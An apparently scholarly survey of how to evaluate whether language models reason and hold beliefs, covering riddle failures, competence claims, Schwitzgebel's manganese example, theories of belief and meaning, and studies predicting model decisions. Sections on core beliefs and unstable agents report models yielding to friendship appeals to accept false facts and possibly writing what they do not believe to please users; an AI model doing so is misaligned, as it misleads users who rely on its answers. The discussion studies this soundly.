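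One of their examples is an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Some users concluded that the models could not reason. But when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that people cannot reason.

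The comparison shows that a model can fail this way and still be able to reason, but it does not show that this model can. To find out, an evaluator could ask the model to list who died and who is operating before it answers. If it lists them correctly and then gives the right answer, the riddle's familiarity is a good explanation of the original error. If it still answers "the mother", that explanation is much weaker.

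Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that the argument depends on how narrowly we define the ability. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If we made this discomfort part of the definition of belief, a model without feelings would have no beliefs, however well it used information. Evaluators should therefore define the ability before they test for it.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend models more boldly. They call it the "Performance–Existence Fallacy" to infer from poor performance that a system has no linguistic or cognitive abilities. Children contradict themselves, invent things and walk away in the middle of conversations, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever then answer three more careful versions of the inference:

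- *Models fail too often.* The failure rate depends on the tasks. An eight-year-old will beat a model on some sets of planning problems and lose on others, so the critic has to explain why one set matters more.
- *Their errors are too extreme.* ChatGPT 3.5 described a man who had crossed the English Channel on foot in 1975, and then said that such a crossing was impossible. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the question assumed a crossing had taken place and that the model had a strong urge to answer whatever it was asked.
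- *They fail at the easiest tasks.* People also make errors in unusual conditions, as when a hollow mask looks like a solid face. Models have a different history, so the conditions that are normal for them may not be the ones that are normal for us.

These replies effectively counter the claim that a few absurd answers prove a model has no mind. But evaluators usually ask a narrower question, such as whether a model can plan, and general comparisons with children don't answer it.

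Cappelen and Dever's safecracker example is more useful for that purpose. A gang hires a safecracker, who then fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang can credit him with that narrower skill and choose its banks accordingly. If his failures follow no pattern, a narrower description would be little more than a list of the safes he opened, so it makes more sense to say that he can crack safes but sometimes fails. An evaluator has the same choice when describing a model's abilities. If the model's failures follow no pattern, she should also report how often it fails, since a safecracker who succeeds nine times in ten is much more reliable than one who succeeds once in ten.

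### What would defeat a claim of competence

One objection to charity is that it makes claims of competence impossible to refute, since a model's defender can always blame the test conditions. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues more generally that the interpretationist approach attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

The objection holds if the defender may choose an excuse after each failure. To answer it, she has to say beforehand what the model can do, what prevented it from doing so, and what should happen once that obstacle is gone. She should then withdraw or narrow her claim in any of the following cases.

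*The model still fails without the obstacle.* Cappelen and Dever suggest that an early version of ChatGPT failed at stacking blocks because it could not remember where the blocks were, not because it could not plan. If so, reminding a model of the position should help. On the similar Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Su and colleagues had a program report the position after every move, and their models did worse. The models and the puzzle were different, but the result gives reason to doubt that poor memory alone explains such failures. Pushkin and Abbé had much more success when they supplied both the position and the best strategy, which supports the narrower claim that their model could carry out a strategy one step at a time.

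*The success does not carry over to new problems.* Grzankowski and colleagues note that a familiar test with new names may not count as new, because the model could have learned the original from its training text. They admit that nobody has a precise measure of how different a problem must be. The defender should at least use problems that differ in structure as well as in names.

*A narrower ability predicts the results better.* Suppose one evaluator thinks a model can judge mathematical reasoning, and another thinks it only checks the final answer. Each should predict the marks the model will give a new set of solutions. If the second evaluator's predictions are clearly more accurate, the first should give up the broader claim.

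An interpreter who finds one obstacle that explains twenty failures has discovered something about the model. The explanation is much less convincing if each failure needs a different obstacle, even if each obstacle is plausible.

An evaluator who tries many prompts until one works may mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. If a model only guesses between two answers and she tries 20 different prompts on ten questions each, there is about a 19% chance that at least one prompt will produce nine or more right answers. She should therefore test the successful prompt on new questions before she credits the model with knowing the answers.

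Claims of incompetence have to meet the same standard. Cappelen and Dever discuss Subbarao Kambhampati's view that models retrieve something close to plans in their training text instead of planning. This view explains what models do instead, as Thagard and Nisbett require, but it also needs evidence. Its defenders should name some plans that retrieval could not produce, and change their minds if a model produces them.

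The marking errors show how such a test could work. The competence claim might be that the model can recognise bad reasoning in at least 90% of cases but that a correct final answer distracts it. To test this, the evaluator removes the final answers from 20 bad solutions and 20 good ones. If the model recognises 18 of the bad solutions and passes nearly all the good ones, the claim has passed a serious test. If it recognises 12 or fewer, the claim is almost certainly false, because a model with a 90% success rate would do so badly less than once in a thousand tests. If it rejects nearly all 40 solutions, it has not shown that it can tell good reasoning from bad.

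## Whether a model that answers both ways believes either answer

Careful testing can show that a model affirms a fact when asked about it but contradicts it when a task depends on it. Schwitzgebel gives an example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Claude answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25, so the answer must be number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

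Claude got the question right on some other attempts, so this reply may have been a slip. But suppose a model gives the following invented answers nearly every time, each in a new conversation.

| Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is cobalt two to the right of manganese? | Yes |
| Which element has atomic number 27? | Cobalt |
| List manganese and the next two elements. | Manganese, iron, cobalt |
| In one word, which element is two to the right of manganese? | Iron |
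| The code for a lock is the symbol of the element two to the right of manganese. What is the code? | Fe |

Whether this model believes that cobalt is two to the right of manganese depends on what belief is.

### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. An extravert is disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever goes on in her brain. A person who is lively with friends but silent at work is neither clearly an extravert nor clearly not one, and no hidden fact about her would settle it. Likewise, someone with only some of the dispositions that make up a belief is in between believing and not believing.

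For Schwitzgebel, these dispositions include conscious experiences such as surprise, so a system without consciousness could be an in-between believer at best. To set that problem aside, he defines "belief*", which depends only on behaviour and on states that can be defined through behaviour. A model has the belief* that P if it:

- consistently affirms P when asked directly;
- often affirms P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
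- rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it;
- commonly draws the conclusions that P supports when they matter to what it writes next;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

The invented model meets the first condition but fails the second and fourth when it works out the code for the lock, so it is an in-between case even of belief*. Schwitzgebel would say that how we describe it should depend on our purpose. We could reasonably say that the model knows where cobalt is if we only wanted to check facts with yes-or-no questions, but not if we wanted it to open the lock.

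Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested the kind of stability that the last condition requires. They argued with 16 models about five well-known facts, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship or raised general doubts about knowledge, but gave no evidence against the facts. In some conversations, models accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Some newer models held out longer.

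Such conversations show that a model can give way, but not how often it does. Sokol and colleagues also counted suspending judgement as giving way. GPT-4o only called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake, which is a weaker failure than asserting that it was fake.

### Information for some purposes only

Other philosophers say that a mind can be fragmented, so that it uses different information on different occasions. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had not noticed the conflict because he had never used all three beliefs at once.

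Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea with the example of someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" but immediately agrees that "dreamt" is one. They describe such a person with a table that pairs each prompt with the information available for answering it. The table of answers about manganese works the same way. Cobalt's position is available to the model when it checks a statement or writes a list, but not when it has to name the element outright or find the code.

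A table like this is more informative than calling the model an in-between believer, because it shows where the model will go wrong. But such a table can describe any behaviour, even random answers. It explains the behaviour only if its rows stand for kinds of task and predict answers to new prompts.

### The internal state behind each answer

On a representational account of belief, the evaluator has to find the internal state that carries the information and check whether it guides the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish information stored in a model's weights from information active while the model processes a prompt. The model in the invented example may store the order of the elements but not activate that information before writing "iron".

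A researcher with access to the weights could use a probe to look for a representation of cobalt just before that answer, and steering to test whether that representation affects the answer. The results could help show whether the model failed to recall cobalt or recalled it but gave more weight to something else.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations. One of their main examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening move left out of its training. Later work suggested that it chose its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, which makes its behaviour look less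 like human reasoning.

Even if the model has representations, it may not believe that cobalt is the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a representation can count as a belief if it does not guide behaviour consistently across prompts. They leave open whether models have beliefs at all.

### The best explanation of the whole record

An interpretationist compares possible descriptions of the model to find the one that best explains everything it does. Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation: its predictions should be accurate, cover many situations and be easy to work out. The next table compares three descriptions of the invented model. The last column shows what each description predicts if an evaluator asks, in one word, which element is two to the right of titanium. The correct answer is chromium, and vanadium is the element in between.

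| Description of the model | Answers it explains | Prediction for titanium |
|---|---|---|
| It believes that cobalt is two to the right of manganese | The first three | Chromium |
| It believes that iron is two to the right of manganese | The last two | Chromium |
| It knows the order but stops one place short unless it writes the list or gets a candidate to check | All five | Vanadium |

If the model answers "vanadium", the third description is the best. Under that description, the model has a true belief about the order of the elements but a faulty way of using it. The description should be narrower if the model makes the mistake only with manganese.

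Lederman and Mahowald accept some inconsistency, since people also misspeak and misremember. Even a made-up answer can reveal a belief. Suppose a model has read only that Lu is a professor of French history, and it adds that she teaches at Harvard. If it then says her office is in Cambridge, it is useful to say that it believes she works at Harvard. If its further answers about Lu are wildly inconsistent, that description is no longer useful, and a model this inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs.

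### Whose mistake it is

Murray Shanahan and others have suggested that a chatbot plays a character, so a false statement may belong to the character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a current version of this idea, in which a model learns many characters from its original training text and later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant".

Role-play plausibly explains the conversation about Barcelona, in which the user had cast the model as a trusting friend. It explains the mistake about iron less well, because a helpful assistant should give the right element. An evaluator can check by asking the model to answer the question again as a chemist, then as a schoolteacher, and then by having it complete a textbook passage that calls for the answer. An error that appears in all three is unlikely to come from playing one particular character.

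Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks which entity would hold the beliefs. It could be the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with a particular conversation as context. If the entity is a character in one conversation, two characters can disagree without either contradicting itself.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection may be that models are too unstable to have beliefs. They consider a similar reply, that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes write what it does not believe. Neither possibility helps much with Claude's answer about manganese, because Claude gave both elements in the same response and a wrong answer to a chemistry question is unlikely to please anyone. Claude may have changed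 its mind while writing, but a person who did that would normally withdraw the first answer.

### Whether the answers mean anything

A more radical objection is that Claude's sentences had no meaning, so Claude did not contradict itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

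Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." If a speaker says this because she thinks she has seen an animal, but the object is a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if everyone around her assumes she means the cricket bat. What she said therefore depends on her intention. They extend the point to all words, since any sound or mark could have had a different meaning. People attribute meaning to a model's output by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

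One argument against intentions in models is that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only at the start of processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, attention then updates each token's vector with information from the surrounding text, so the vectors for the two uses can differ. That weakens the argument, although different vectors alone don't amount to an intention.

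Lederman and Mahowald first defend a less radical view, on which models resemble photocopiers or libraries. A photocopy of a biography has meaning because the original did, even though the photocopier intends nothing. A model's new sentences could similarly inherit their meaning from its training text. But Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that this view cannot easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, because nobody used it for him there.

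The name might refer to Robespierre because of the intentions of the person who wrote the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that it would still seem to refer to him if a random process had produced the same prompt. If the reference came from the reader instead, a frog that made a sound like "rain" before wet weather would also be using the English word, since listeners could learn something from it. The reference has a simple explanation if the model has beliefs and intentions, so Lederman and Mahowald count the case as some evidence that it has them, in the interpretationist's sense.

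Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond to the comparison with photocopiers by imagining a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means different things by them. Training on that text would produce the same model, so they conclude that the model's output is not sensitive to meaning. They would presumably say that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre only in the reader's pretence. The name example cannot settle the dispute, because it relies on the judgement that the name really refers to him.

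An evaluator can mark Claude's answer without taking a side. Even if the answer has only ersatz meaning, a reader who trusts "27, which is iron" will form a false belief. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation that adds most to the reader's knowledge. That is sensible for someone looking for facts, but an evaluator who always did it could interpret real mistakes as correct answers.

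### Whether models ought to be consistent

It is also unclear whether inconsistency is a fault in a model. A toaster is not irrational, because standards of rationality do not apply to it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that these standards apply to some language models but not to others.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is supposed to be true. Someone who imagines she is the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't, but she does if she believes it. A model trained only to predict text has internal states that are supposed to help it predict. Since the text contains contradictions, a model can predict it well without being consistent. They conclude that such models generally do not have beliefs and that norms of coherence do not apply to them.

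Further training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. So can training text that developers have selected for its truth, or a camera that connects the model to the world. Being true may then be part of the function of the model's states. If so, the norms apply, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the possible weakness that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and they can be wrong.

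The norms also cover degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's degree of belief in P by asking whether P is the case. If a is the total probability of answers that agree and d that of answers that disagree, the degree of belief is

a / (a + d).

Suppose the question is whether cobalt is element 27. If a = 0.45, d = 0.15 and the remaining probability goes to evasive answers, the model's degree of belief is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If the same method gives 0.60 for the claim that cobalt is *not* element 27, the two degrees of belief add up to 1.35, when they should add up to 1.

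A result by the philosopher James Joyce shows why this is a fault in anything that aims at truth. Each degree of belief is scored by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so lower totals are better. Lowering both numbers by 0.175, from 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.575 and 0.425, improves the total whatever the facts are.

| | Total for 0.75 and 0.60 | Total for 0.575 and 0.425 |
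|---|---|---|
| Cobalt is element 27 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Cobalt is not element 27 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Even when the norms apply, an inconsistency may not show that the model is irrational. The model may have learned the contradiction from its training text, as its original training required. Hofweber and colleagues say that separating the two explanations requires training text whose consistency researchers control. The training text is a weak explanation for contradictory answers about cobalt, since few authors can have written that element 27 is iron. It is a more plausible explanation for contradictory answers about a popular myth that some authors repeat and others correct.

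Their measure also uses only direct questions, so it would give the invented model a high degree of belief about cobalt and miss its error with the lock.

### Predicting the next error

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, three about how likely something was and 13 about a decision that depended on it.

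Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. When the best models were asked for a probability, that answer alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

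The method can also show that an apparent contradiction has a simple cause. If an event has probability p, a bet that wins r points if it happens and loses 1 point if it does not is worth pr − (1 − p) points on average. This is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1), so with r = 2, a model should accept the bet when p is above one third. Suppose a model gives the event a probability of 60% but declines the bet. If it accepts such bets whenever its stated probability is above 70%, one degree of belief explains both answers. The model is too cautious about betting, and more facts about the event would not correct that. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a decision as a bet, while the strongest model showed little of this.

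These results concern uncertain questions, and a good average can hide contradictions in particular cases. The estimate may also apply to only one conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, about half of the variation in the models' probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's next decision should therefore ask for its probability in the same conversation.

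Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The evaluator of the invented model could likewise deny that it has beliefs and still predict its mistakes. She can predict that it will often name the element one place before the right one when it has to answer immediately, and that writing out the list first will correct this. Telling the model that cobalt is element 27 should help less, because it already gives that answer when asked.

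She can test these predictions on 20 other elements. If the model names six correctly when it answers immediately and 19 when it writes the list first, she knows which prompts to avoid and which repair to use. If the errors occur only with iron and cobalt, she should look for a problem specific to those elements.

She cannot accuse the model of lying without asking what it believed, because a liar has to believe that what they say is false. The right answers elsewhere in the record show that the model could produce "cobalt", but not that it believed the answer was cobalt when it wrote "iron".
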